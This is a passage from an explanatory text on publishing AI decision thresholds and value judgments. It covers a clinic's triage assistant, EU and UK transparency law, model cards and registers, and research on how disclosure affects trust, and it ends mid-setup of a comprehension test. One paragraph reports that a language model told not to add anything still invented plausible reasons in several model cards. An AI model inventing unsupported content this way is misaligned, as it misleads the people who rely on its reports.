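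British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but regretted that it lacked a duty to report, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The federal minister had told her that he preferred guidelines. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms objects in *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that companies will probably read even the disclosure rule as encouragement to pass private chats to the police. That could happen if only the number of notifications is published, because a low number might look like negligence. Publishing the number of unfounded notifications as well would give companies a reason to avoid reporting too much as well as too little. In early December the bill was before a parliamentary committee, and MediaPolicy.ca expected changes to it (*The Safe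 Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

The evidence about OpenAI's competitors is indirect. Laidlaw says that every AI company sets its own policy on when to inform the police. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that the federal AI minister had demanded details of the safety protocols of AI platforms operating in Canada, which he probably would not have needed to do if they had all published clear rules. The words "if any" in the bill allow for companies that have no criteria. Without a written rule, a company's threshold depends on which employee reads the conversation.

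The company in the invented example could explain its own chain in a paragraph:

> Last year our software flagged about 100,000 users for possible violence, and our staff read their conversations. We investigated 1,009 of them further and referred 26 to the police. We refer people when we think they may soon seriously hurt someone else, even if they have not named a victim or a date. The police found a plan in 6 cases and no danger in 14. We never learned the outcome of the other 6. We also know of one person we investigated but did not refer who later attacked someone. In October we lowered our standard for referrals, and we are applying the new standard to accounts we closed earlier in the year. We expect to refer about 80 more people a year who are not planning violence, and about 2 more who are.

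The last sentence would be the hardest for a company to publish, and it is the one users and ministers would need to argue about the threshold itself.

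## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Organisations that keep a threshold, list or escalation rule secret usually give one of four reasons: publishing it would let people evade it, let competitors copy it, expose private information or help attackers. The test for each reason is what the information would let readers do that they can't do already. It helps to apply this test separately to the exact setting, the reasons for choosing it, its error rates and the name of the person responsible, because an organisation with a good case for hiding the setting often has no case for hiding the rest.

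### When publication invites gaming

People *game* a system when they change what it measures without changing what the measurement is meant to show. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a two-move game in which an organisation announces its rule and people then alter their data if doing so is worth it to them.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores 600. A loan is worth £200 to each applicant, who can artificially raise their score for £10 a point. Everyone who scores between 580 and 600 will then pay to reach 600. A lender who expects this can raise the threshold to 620, which only people with an honest score of 600 or more can afford to reach. But an applicant with an honest score of 605 now has to spend £150 to get a loan that the lender wants to give her. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019)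 shows that this burden can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group, whose members may have to pay more for each point.

In Colombia in the late 1990s, interviewers gave each household a poverty score, and households below a threshold qualified for welfare programmes. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) reports that scores suddenly began to bunch just below the threshold at about the time the government released the formula to local officials. The bunching was greater where elections for mayor were close, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. Hiding the formula from the public would not have helped, because the people abusing it seem to have been insiders.

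The officials needed the formula as well as the threshold. A patient who learns that the clinic's threshold is 0.40 can't see how a message scores, or work out which words would raise the score. Nor could a burglar adjust his face to score 0.79 instead of 0.80, so the fear of evasion does little to justify the British police in withholding their threshold. (A mask would help him at any setting.)

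A threshold is much easier to game when people can see the quantity it applies to. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split a large deposit into several small ones to avoid being reported. Congress left the threshold public and, in 1986, made the splitting a crime. Banks also use unpublished rules to watch for suspicious patterns.

Keyword lists are the easiest to game, because anyone who reads one knows what to write or avoid. Keeping a list secret protects it only partly, since people also learn by trial and error. Social media users write "unalive" instead of "kill" without having seen any platform's list.

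At the clinic, patients mostly want the assistant to flag their messages, so publishing the list of phrases would help some patients whose emergencies it now misses. Suppose that, after publication, 10 of the 35 emergencies that now wait in the queue each month contained a listed phrase, and 50 patients with routine questions used one to jump the queue. That would be 5 false alarms for each extra emergency flagged, fewer than the current 7. If 200 patients jumped the queue, there would be 20 false alarms for each extra emergency, and the clinic might want to withdraw the list. The clinic can find out by publishing the list for a few months and counting the extra emergencies and false alarms.

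The risk in publishing an escalation rule comes mostly from its details. Someone planning an attack who knew which signs lead a chatbot company's reviewers to call the police could avoid them, but knowing how many past referrals proved unfounded would not help. OpenAI may therefore be right to withhold its detailed referral criteria, but that does not justify withholding the number of unfounded referrals.

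People can't game a système based on facts they can't change. A family in Allegheny County can't undo a spell on probation ten years ago, so the county could publish the weight it gives that record without inviting evasion. In other cases, the organisation wants people to change the behaviour it measures. If a credit score rises when people pay bills on time, publishing this will lead some of them to pay on time. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) examines when a designer can reward real effort like this instead of tricks.

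Secrecy can also increase errors. Applicants who don't know a lender's rule may guess it from their friends' results, and the lender then has to predict how they will act on guesses that may be wrong. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which a lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

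Under EU law, a trade secret must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A vendor's model weights fit this description, and a list of several thousand keywords that took months to compile might too. A threshold rarely does. The clinic's 0.40 would be useless to a rival vendor because it has no meaning on another model's scale. An escalation rule that sends flagged messages to the nurse on call has little commercial value as a secret either. Keeping bad error rates secret does have commercial value, but at the expense of the vendor's customers and their patients.

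Privacy is a reason to withhold details of individual cases, but seldom settings. A threshold of 0.40 reveals nothing about any patient, but a quotation from a missed message might reveal private information, particularly if it appears with a date and a language. A table with only two emergencies in one cell might do the same, so the clinic can combine several months of data until the counts are large enough. If staff have received threats, it can give the head nurse's job title instead of their name. Similarly, a company can publish its rule for calling the police without identifying anyone it reported.

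Security can be a good reason to withhold details, even for a clinic. Someone could send thousands of messages containing "chest pain" at 2 a.m. and bury the real emergencies. Cryptographers have long tried to build ciphers that stay safe even if an attacker knows everything except the key, which the owner can replace if it leaks. A keyword list has no separate key, and an attacker could guess "chest pain" without seeing the list. The clinic would do better to limit how many messages one account can send and keep that limit private. It should still tell patients how few nurses work at night. Knowing the threshold would hardly help the attacker.

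### What to publish when the setting stays secret

An organisation that has to hide its threshold also needs to be careful about publishing its implied cost ratio, because anyone can calculate one from the other if the scores are calibrated. If it treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the threshold is 0.40. It can disclose less by publishing a range. From "We treat a miss as between 1 and 3 times as bad as a false alarm", readers can work out only that the threshold is between 0.25 and 0.50, but they can still dispute the value judgment.

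Where people try to evade a system, false positive rates are usually safer to publish than miss rates. Knowing how often a benefits office wrongly flags honest claimants would be little help to a fraudster, but a breakdown of the false claims it misses might be. If the office published that it detects 40% of false claims about rent but 5% of those about savings, fraudsters would know to lie about savings. The office could publish one overall detection rate and give the breakdown to an auditor.

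Britain's Department for Work and Pensions withheld more than this. In December 2024, the *Guardian* reported on the department's own fairness analysis of a model that flags benefit claims for fraud checks. The analysis found disparities by age, among other characteristics, but officials blacked out which age groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly. A gang with a stock of stolen identities might conceivably use that information, but an ordinary claimant can't change their age to avoid a check, and claimants in the affected group have the most reason to want to know.

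The reasons for a setting and the name of the person responsible are even harder to misuse. "Our head nurse chose these phrases because they can be signs of a heart attack" doesn't help anyone evade the list, and it lets patients know whom to ask about it.

### European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings have settled much of what this means.

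In the first, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, a defence that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) rejected. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a "determining role", calculating it is itself a decision under the GDPR. Otherwise, there might have been nobody who had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated it.

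The second ruling settled what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested her credit was very good. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. One suitable method is to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically put trade secrets ahead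 of the customer's right to an explanation.

German courts have since had to apply these rulings. In four cases, the Federal Court of Justice had to decide whether, and how far, SCHUFA must explain how it produces a score, as Janal (2026) describes in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, the court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy in October 2026 and required it to explain how it weighs each type of data. A lower court in Dresden must now rehear the cases. The rulings attracted little notice because SCHUFA is already replacing the old model, but Hubrig (2026) warns in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts") that they set a dangerous course.

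Germany also has a new provision on scoring, in force since 20 November 2026. In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), its data-protection authorities take the view that the provision creates an exception to the ban on automated decisions. They also want companies to consider its restrictions on particular data when a score does not lead to an automated decision.

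The great strength of these rights is that the affected person holds them. They cover the data and the weights, and a good explanation, such as "With one fewer unpaid bill, you would have got the contract," can reveal roughly where a threshold lies. But neither CJEU ruling requires a company to explain the value judgment, which is how many reliable customers it was willing to turn away to avoid one who wouldn't pay. In the Austrian case, the phone company may have made that judgment, not Dun & Bradstreet.

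A nurse reads the messages that the assistant flags, but software alone leaves the rest in the queue. If the clinic were in the EU, the patients whose emergencies the assistant missed would therefore have the best claim to an explanation, but they are also the least likely to ask for one.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act comes closer to requiring disclosure of the value judgment, but mostly in documents that patients will never see. The provider of a *high-risk* system must write technical documentation, which under *Annex IV* includes the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is "designed to optimise for", and its accuracy for particular groups. A provider would find it hard to describe the clinic's assistant honestly under these headings without explaining why the preset threshold is 0.40.

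Annex IV also requires providers to document decisions about "any possible trade-off", but only in the technical solutions they adopted to meet the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. A record of a trade-off could mislead because, as Fazelpour notes, some equally accurate models are fairer than others. A provider that records giving up fairness for accuracy should therefore also record whether it looked for a model that was both fair and accurate.

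Regulators can demand this file, but the public has no right to it. The file also covers only the provider's decisions. If the clinic moves the threshold from 0.40 to 0.10, the vendor may never learn of the change, and its file will still contain the reasons for 0.40.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the clinic's instructions for use to include the expected level of accuracy, the circumstances that might affect it, any information the deployer needs to interpret the output and, "when appropriate", performance for particular groups. If the instructions gave the misses and false alarms at several thresholds, a clinic could make its own value judgment. But a vendor might argue that an AUC satisfies the requirement, and nobody can work out from an AUC how the vendor weighed misses against false alarms.

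Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed both from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers later copies of the same model, so a vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without writing the file. It is unclear whether moving a threshold counts as a significant design change.

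The European Commission's *Article 86* gives patients themselves the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A threshold could well be one of the "main elements", but the courts will have to decide whether the reasons for it are too.

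The July regulation did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right it grants before then. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because of the GDPR. It could still matter where a person makes the final decision on a system's advice, since the GDPR's right is weakest there.

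### Public registers and published audits

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public records about the algorithmic tools that government uses. Since 2024, government policy has required central departments to publish a record for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. Each record names a responsible owner and covers the tool's purpose, the alternatives considered, the role of human reviewers, and the model's performance. A department could explain its threshold under those headings, but it could also complete them all without saying how it weighed one kind of error against the other.

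Departments were slow to publish even that much. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records as of January 2025. The standard also allows exemptions, including for information that would help people game a tool.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary of it, and notify applicants before using the tool. The audit compares how groups defined by sex and race fare, so it measures one effect of a value judgment but does not require anyone to explain that judgment.

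For tools that give scores, the published ratio may not measure the effect at the employer's threshold. The city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above it, but the employer interviews only the top scorers, who include 8% of the men and 2% of the women. The published ratio would be 1, which looks like equality, although a woman would be only a quarter as likely as a man to get an interview.

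A tool can treat groups equally and still be useless. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. An audit that only compares groups would not detect this failure.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it gives employers wide discretion to decide whether their tools are covered. An applicant who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law.

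Enforcement has not settled that question either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller's auditors called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's agency had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

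### What the clinic should give to whom

A clinic that did only what these laws require could keep its value judgment almost entirely to itself. If it wants patients to understand the judgment, it might divide its information like this:

| Information | Patients | Staff | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and implied cost ratio | Yes, with the number of emergencies missed | Yes | Yes, with all past settings |
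| Reasons for the threshold, and who chose it | Yes | Yes | Yes, with minutes of the meetings |
| Errors, overall and by language | Yes, over enough months to protect individuals | Yes, every month | Yes, with the labelled sample behind them |
| Keyword list | Purpose, error counts and examples; the full list on request unless queue-jumping becomes common | Full list | Full list, matching rules and the number of matches for each phrase |
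| Night-time escalation rule | Who reads flagged messages, how long it takes, and when to telephone instead | Yes, with the rota | Yes, with response times |
| Limit on messages from one account | That a limit exists | Only those who maintain the system | Yes |
| Model weights and code | No | No | Yes, under a confidentiality agreement with the vendor |
| Patients' messages and scores | Their own | Only those treating the patient | A sample without names |

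Staff need almost everything, because a nurse who doesn't know that the assistant misses 40 emergencies a month may trust an unflagged message too much. For each item it withholds from patients, the clinic should record who made the decision, why, and when someone will review it. The auditor can then check whether the reason still holds. None of these laws would require the clinic to appoint an auditor, so it would have to choose to pay for one.

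## Writing the disclosure and testing it on readers

Having settled what patients, staff and an auditor may each see, the clinic has to write it down. A *disclosure statement* tells the people a system affects which value judgments it contains, who made them and with what effect. Someone who might disagree with the judgment needs seven things from it:

1. the choice the organisation made
2. the alternatives it rejected
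3. the tradeoff between them, in counts of people
4. who bears the errors
5. who decided, when and why
6. what would change the decision
7. how to object

Readers can easily mistake the direction of the choice if the disclosure omits the rejected alternatives. The clinic accepted extra missed emergencies to spare its nurses, but its assistant sounds cautious because it produces more false alarms than missed emergencies. Only a comparison with a lower threshold reveals the trade-off. The disclosure also needs to state what would change the decision, so that readers can hold the clinic to it. Patients can check whether the clinic kept a promise to lower the threshold once it hired a second night nurse, while "We review our settings regularly" commits it to very little.

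Most technical work on explaining AI leaves out the value judgments in a system's design. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, gives the example of Nora, a competent applicant whom a hiring program recommends rejecting. The usual methods show how the finished model reached that recommendation, or which details of her CV counted against her. Kasirzadeh argues that a full explanation also covers the program's design and the value judgments in it.

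### The clinic's statement

The figures have to describe the whole assistant, including the keyword list. The list catches 5 more emergencies a month and adds 35 false alarms, so the assistant catches 65 emergencies, misses 35 and raises 75 false alarms. Suppose that 4 of the 5 extra emergencies were in English, so that the assistant misses 18 of 70 emergencies in English and 17 of 30 in Spanish. Suppose also that the clinic reruns the same messages with the same list and a threshold of 0.10, and gets 9 misses and 190 false alarms.

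The version for patients has three sentences:

> If your problem could be urgent, please call instead of writing, because our computer program leaves about 35 in every 100 emergencies waiting among the routine messages. When emergencies are written in Spanish, it leaves more than half of them waiting. A more cautious setting would leave about 9 in 100 waiting, but it would send our nurses about 115 more false alarms a month, and we have only one nurse at night. To object to the setting we chose, or to find out how the program handled one of your messages, contact Jo Marsh, our head nurse.

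The version for auditors takes half a page:

> Since 12 January the assistant has flagged messages that score 0.40 or more, or that contain a phrase on our list. In March it handled 10,000 messages, about 100 of them emergencies. It caught 65 emergencies, missed 35 and raised 75 false alarms. It missed 18 of the 70 emergencies written in English and 17 of the 30 written in Spanish, which it reads in machine translation. We estimated the misses from the attached labelled sample. We rejected a threshold of 0.10, which would have missed 9 emergencies and raised 190 false alarms with the same messages and list. Our choice makes sense only if a missed emergency is less than about 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Jo Marsh and two managers made the decision on 8 January. The only reason recorded in the minutes is that a single nurse covers the night. Until April, nobody had asked patients, looked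 at the results by language or worked out the ratio. We will move to 0.10 when a second night nurse starts. If the assistant still misses more than a third of the Spanish emergencies in July, a nurse who reads Spanish will open all the Spanish messages. Patients can ask Marsh to recheck a message or change the rule, and will get an answer within ten days. Five patients objected between January and March, and we added two phrases to the list as a result.

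The short version leaves out the threshold, since 0.40 means little to someone who can't see a score, but the clinic can post the long version for any patient who wants it. It should also publish both versions in Spanish and have a person translate them, because the translation program may be the reason the system misses emergencies described in Spanish.

### What existing formats have room for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed the *model card*, a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses, test results and limits. The card should include the model's decision thresholds and the reasons for choosing them. Ideally, an online card would also have a slider that lets readers see the results at other thresholds. The paper recommends that developers report every type of error and explain which ones they prioritised.

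The two example cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" show how hard the field is to fill. The card for a program that detects smiles gives a threshold of 0.5 and notes that four error rates all fall between 4% and 14% at that threshold. That balance may be why the developers chose 0.5, or they may have kept the usual default and noticed the balance later. The other card, for a program that scores online comments for toxicity, reports a measure that doesn't depend on any threshold. This is reasonable, because each website that uses the scores would set its own threshold. It also shows a limit of the format, because a model card describes a model, and the clinic made its most important choice after somebody else had built the model.

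*Value Cards* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a teaching kit, makes the rejected alternatives much easier to see. Shen, Wu and colleagues trained a family of models to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and put eight of them on cards with their error rates, overall and by race. Further cards describe a judge, a defendant, a community member and a fairness campaigner, and what each cares about most. A third set is a checklist of questions about who might be harmed and how badly. The kit has no place to record who decided or how to object, since no court was using the models. But a clinic could borrow the side-by-side comparison by making one card for each threshold it considered.

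Public registers list the AI systems that governments use. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records from 16 registers and inventories covering 72 countries. It sorted their contents into 23 kinds of information, and thresholds were not among them. Only the US federal inventory had a field for appeals, and only the US and Dutch ones had a field for risks.

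Officials don't always fill in the fields a register has. The US inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but on average each was filled in for only 55% of entries, and officials often left the one on appeals blank. Argentina's had five fields, all complete. A government can reach a perfect completion rate by requesting less information. In Britain, a named senior official is responsible for the accuracy of each record, but nobody reviews or verifies the record, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026).

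The formats compare as follows:

| | Model card | Value Cards | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Developers, buyers and other users | Students and practitioners | The public |
| Threshold and reason | A field for both | Neither | Rarely a field for either |
| Rejected alternatives | Visible if the card has a slider | Eight models side by side | A field in the British template |
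| Errors by group | Yes | Yes, by race | Seldom |
| Who decided | The developer | Nobody | The responsible body, sometimes a named official |
| How to object | A contact for comments | No | A field in the US inventory only |

Registers may do more good inside government than outside it. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews research in which regulators and campaigners found the Dutch register's entries of limited use. Only 5% of the entries included an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. Yet filling them in made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and how they were managing its risks. The clinic might get the same benefit, since nobody there had compared the misses by language until someone had to write the sentence about them.

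### How often documents explain a threshold

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) give the most direct count of how often model cards leave out thresholds, in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. They selected 48 long English cards, each from a different organisation, from the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They then sorted each card's contents into the standard fields. The field for thresholds was empty in 45 of the 48 cards, more often than any other field. Every card described the model's intended uses.

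Some of those blanks are legitimate, because many of the models generate text, images or speech and may have no threshold to report. Even so, at most three of the 48 cards gave a reason for a threshold, although all 48 were good cards, chosen for their length and popularity.

Ordinary cards contain much less. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that 96% of the cards inspected had no information on bias, risks and limitations. The 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth, while more than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with ethical guidelines and found that developers wrote mostly about their models' capabilities and reliability, and tended to neglect fairness and users' autonomy.

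Medical software is a fairer test because much of it does sort patients by a threshold. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, checked the documents that Epic gave hospitals in 2021 for 12 of its most widely used models, including the one for sepsis. All 12 reported an AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Only 42% reported *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that a model catches, so most left out how many cases the model would miss. None reported how uncertain its figures were.

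Epic may have improved its documents since, but newer products have the same gap. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 168 medical devices with AI in 2024. Fewer than a fifth had complete public figures for sensitivity and *specificity* (the share of people without the condition whom a device correctly does not flag), according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Readers usually can't tell whom the errors affect either. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at 691 devices and found no demographic information on the people studied for 95.5% of them.

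### Common failures

The sentence "We balance safety and privacy" fits almost any setting. The clinic could say that it balances safety and workload at a threshold of 0.10, 0.40 or 0.90. A quick way to check such a sentence is to look for a setting it would rule out.

The model card for the toxicity program lists five values that guide the makers' work: community, transparency, inclusivity, privacy and topic-neutrality. It states a consequence only for privacy, which is that the program ignores a user's earlier comments when it scores a new one. Because the card states this, a moderator who wants to catch repeat offenders can disagree with it. The makers would have to explain what they did, or declined to do, because of the other four values before readers could disagree with those too.

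**A ratio without counts.** "We accept 4.4 false alarms for each extra emergency" could apply equally to a clinic that could catch 26 more emergencies a month and a hospital chain that could catch 26,000. Percentages can hide just as much. One of the eight models in *Value Cards* is right 70.4% of the time, wrongly flags 10.1% of the defendants who don't reoffend, and misses 65.2% of those who do.

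A determined reader can work out the counts. If *p* is the share of defendants who reoffend, the model's overall error rate is 0.652*p* + 0.101(1 − *p*), which must equal 0.296, so *p* is about 0.354. Of 1,000 defendants, 354 reoffend, and the model misses 231 of them. It also wrongly flags 65 of the other 646. Hardly any readers will do this algebra, and they can't tell from "right 70% of the time" that the model misses most of the defendants who reoffend.

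Counts help even trained readers. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 German physicians test results and had them estimate the chance that a patient was ill. With percentages, about 10% of the answers were right. With the same information as counts of people, 46% were. (More than half were still wrong, so counts are no guarantee.)

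**Reasons can be invented after the fact.** Someone who has to fill in a box marked "reason" will usually think of one, and a language model can do the same. Toma and colleagues instructed a language model, since superseded, to rearrange existing cards without adding anything. It still added unsupported material to the section on why the developers had chosen their training data in 8 of the 48 cards, and to the matching section on test data in 7. The researchers think it inferred motives from features such as the size of the model described in the card. These inventions are hard to spot because they are plausible, and they could end up in a clinic's statement, since a busy clinic may well have an AI system draft it.

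The remedy is to tie each reason to a written record from the time, as the clinic does with its minutes. If nobody recorded a reason, the writers should admit that in the statement. Peljto and colleagues cite a similar recommendation that public bodies justify missing information in registers instead of leaving the field empty.

**A disclosure can shift responsibility to someone else.** *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) examines the Canadian government's register of its AI systems. One entry describes software that verifies identity documents for people who need a social insurance number. It emphasises how quickly and reliably the software works "when certain criteria are met" and plays down blurred images and new kinds of fraud, so officers have to deal with the awkward cases that the software has already classified with confidence. Other entries do not mention uncertainty.

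A disclosure statement can also shift blame onto its readers. "Patients remain responsible for seeking urgent care" makes every missed emergency the patient's fault. The clinic's advice to telephone comes close to doing the same. It stays honest because the clinic admits how often its program fails and who decided to accept that failure rate, and because the clinic is still responsible for an emergency that sits in its queue. Some patients will write anyway, perhaps because they can't speak freely on the telephone.

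### What disclosure does to readers and writers

Some evidence suggests that people can learn to understand a tradeoff between errors. Shen and colleagues tried their cards on a university class in 2020. Students took a quiz, studied the cards, discussed in teams which model to recommend, and took a second quiz a week later. Among the 53 students who took both quizzes, the average score rose from 0.68 to 0.84, and the average number of measures they said a designer should consider rose from 2.3 to 2.8. Many students first favoured the most accurate model, and several said the discussion had changed their minds. Ten of the 14 teams agreed on a model.

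This is encouraging, but every student used the cards, so the study can't separate the cards' effect from that of a week of ordinary teaching or practice at quizzes. The two quizzes also used different examples, one about reoffending and one about loans. And the students were taking a course about AI and had about an hour to argue, while a patient with chest pain gets only three sentences to read.

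More detail doesn't always help people trust a system. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied 103 students in an online course whose software adjusted the grades they gave one another. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of the adjustment. Adding the underlying figures to the explanation reduced their trust again. The experiment measured trust, not understanding, so it doesn't show that the clinic should hide its figures, but it is a reason to offer patients the short version first.

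Admitting to a value judgment may also make readers doubt the person who admits it. Kevin Elliott and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with several hundred Americans each, reported in *Values in environmental research* (2017). Participants read about a scientist who had studied bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and only some versions included a statement of the scientist's values. The researchers found preliminary evidence that acknowledging values can reduce a scientist's credibility. The effect depended on whether readers shared the values, whether the scientist's conclusion ran against those values, and whether the scientist was recommending a policy. When Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato repeated part of the work in *Values disclosures and trust in science* (2022), readers placed more trust in a scientist who concluded that the chemical was harmful, so a speaker's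 conclusion may affect trust as much as openness about values does.

People expect a clinic to have priorities, though they might not expect a scientist to. Patients may therefore be less shocked to learn that a clinic weighs their safety against its staffing than to learn that a chemist has a view on public health, but they may also be angrier.

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the people who disclose. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested an average of about $16. When advisers were paid for high guesses, their suggestions averaged about $20 if this incentive was secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not enough, and they earned less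 than guessers who hadn't been told of the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who had given a warning felt freer to exaggerate, and may also have exaggerated to make up for the expected discount.

The same thing could happen at the clinic. Once its managers have told patients that it misses 35 emergencies in 100, they may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and the second night nurse may seem less urgent. But the advisers in the coin experiment could not give up their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers that choice, and found that having to disclose conflicts led more of them to avoid having any. The clinic can change its threshold, so its position is closer to that of the advisers in the 2014 study, provided that someone later checks whether it did.

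Telling people about a default does little to reduce its influence. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues had people complete a hypothetical end-of-life care form with an option already selected, either to prolong life or to favour comfort. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose and others afterwards, with a chance to revise. The default still influenced choices in both cases. Suppose the clinic let patients tick a box to have a nurse read all their messages right away. Most would probably leave it unticked, even if a notice explained why it was there, so the clinic couldn't defend its threshold by pointing out that patients knew about the box.

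### Whether openness can damage deserved trust

The philosopher Stephen John makes a more basic objection in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018). He argues that people ought to trust scientists when scientists are reliable, but many people have a false picture of how reliable science works, in which good scientists simply record the facts. If scientists reveal their real practices, which involve judgment and persuasion, these people will conclude that something is wrong and stop trusting scientists who deserve their trust.

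One of John's examples is "Climategate". In 2009 someone hacked and published the emails of climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Inquiries cleared the researchers of fraud, but the emails still looked bad to people who expected scientists never to discuss how to present their results. At the clinic, a patient who thinks good medicine involves no value judgments might stop believing the nurses too after reading that managers chose how many emergencies to miss.

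The clinic could correct the false picture by adding that every threshold misses some emergencies or raises some false alarms. John's argument allows for this in principle, but teaching people how expertise works takes years, and a startling disclosure does its damage much sooner.

Another reply is that openness comes in many forms. In *A Taxonomy of Transparency in Science*, Elliott distinguishes them by purpose, audience and content, among other things, and argues that these distinctions help answer common objections. Releasing thousands of private emails without context is one of the worst forms. A statement written for patients that puts the choice next to its reason and its alternative is much harder for them to misread.

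In *Democratic Values* (2021), S. Andrew Schroeder accepts part of the objection and agrees that openness about values doesn't give people who reject those values any reason to trust the result. He wants scientists to rely on the values of the public or its representatives where they can. Before setting the threshold, the clinic would therefore ask patients how they would weigh a missed emergency against a false alarm. Disclosing their answers would be better than disclosing three people's opinion, however well it was stated.

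John's argument also depends on the trust being deserved, and at the clinic some of it isn't. A patient who trusts the assistant to bring an emergency to a nurse at once will be wrong about 35 times in 100, or 17 times in 30 if the message is in Spanish, so losing that trust might save the patient's life. His argument is stronger against a disclosure about a very reliable system, such as an alarm that misses one fire in 100,000, because a frightening sentence about the missed fire might lead people to unplug the alarm.

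### A small comprehension test

Before it publishes the short statement, the clinic can find out whether patients understand it. It needs 80 patients, 40 who read English and 40 who read Spanish. Half of each group, picked at random, read the new statement. The others read "Our assistant applies the clinic's criteria to your message." The clinic then takes the text away and puts three questions to everyone:

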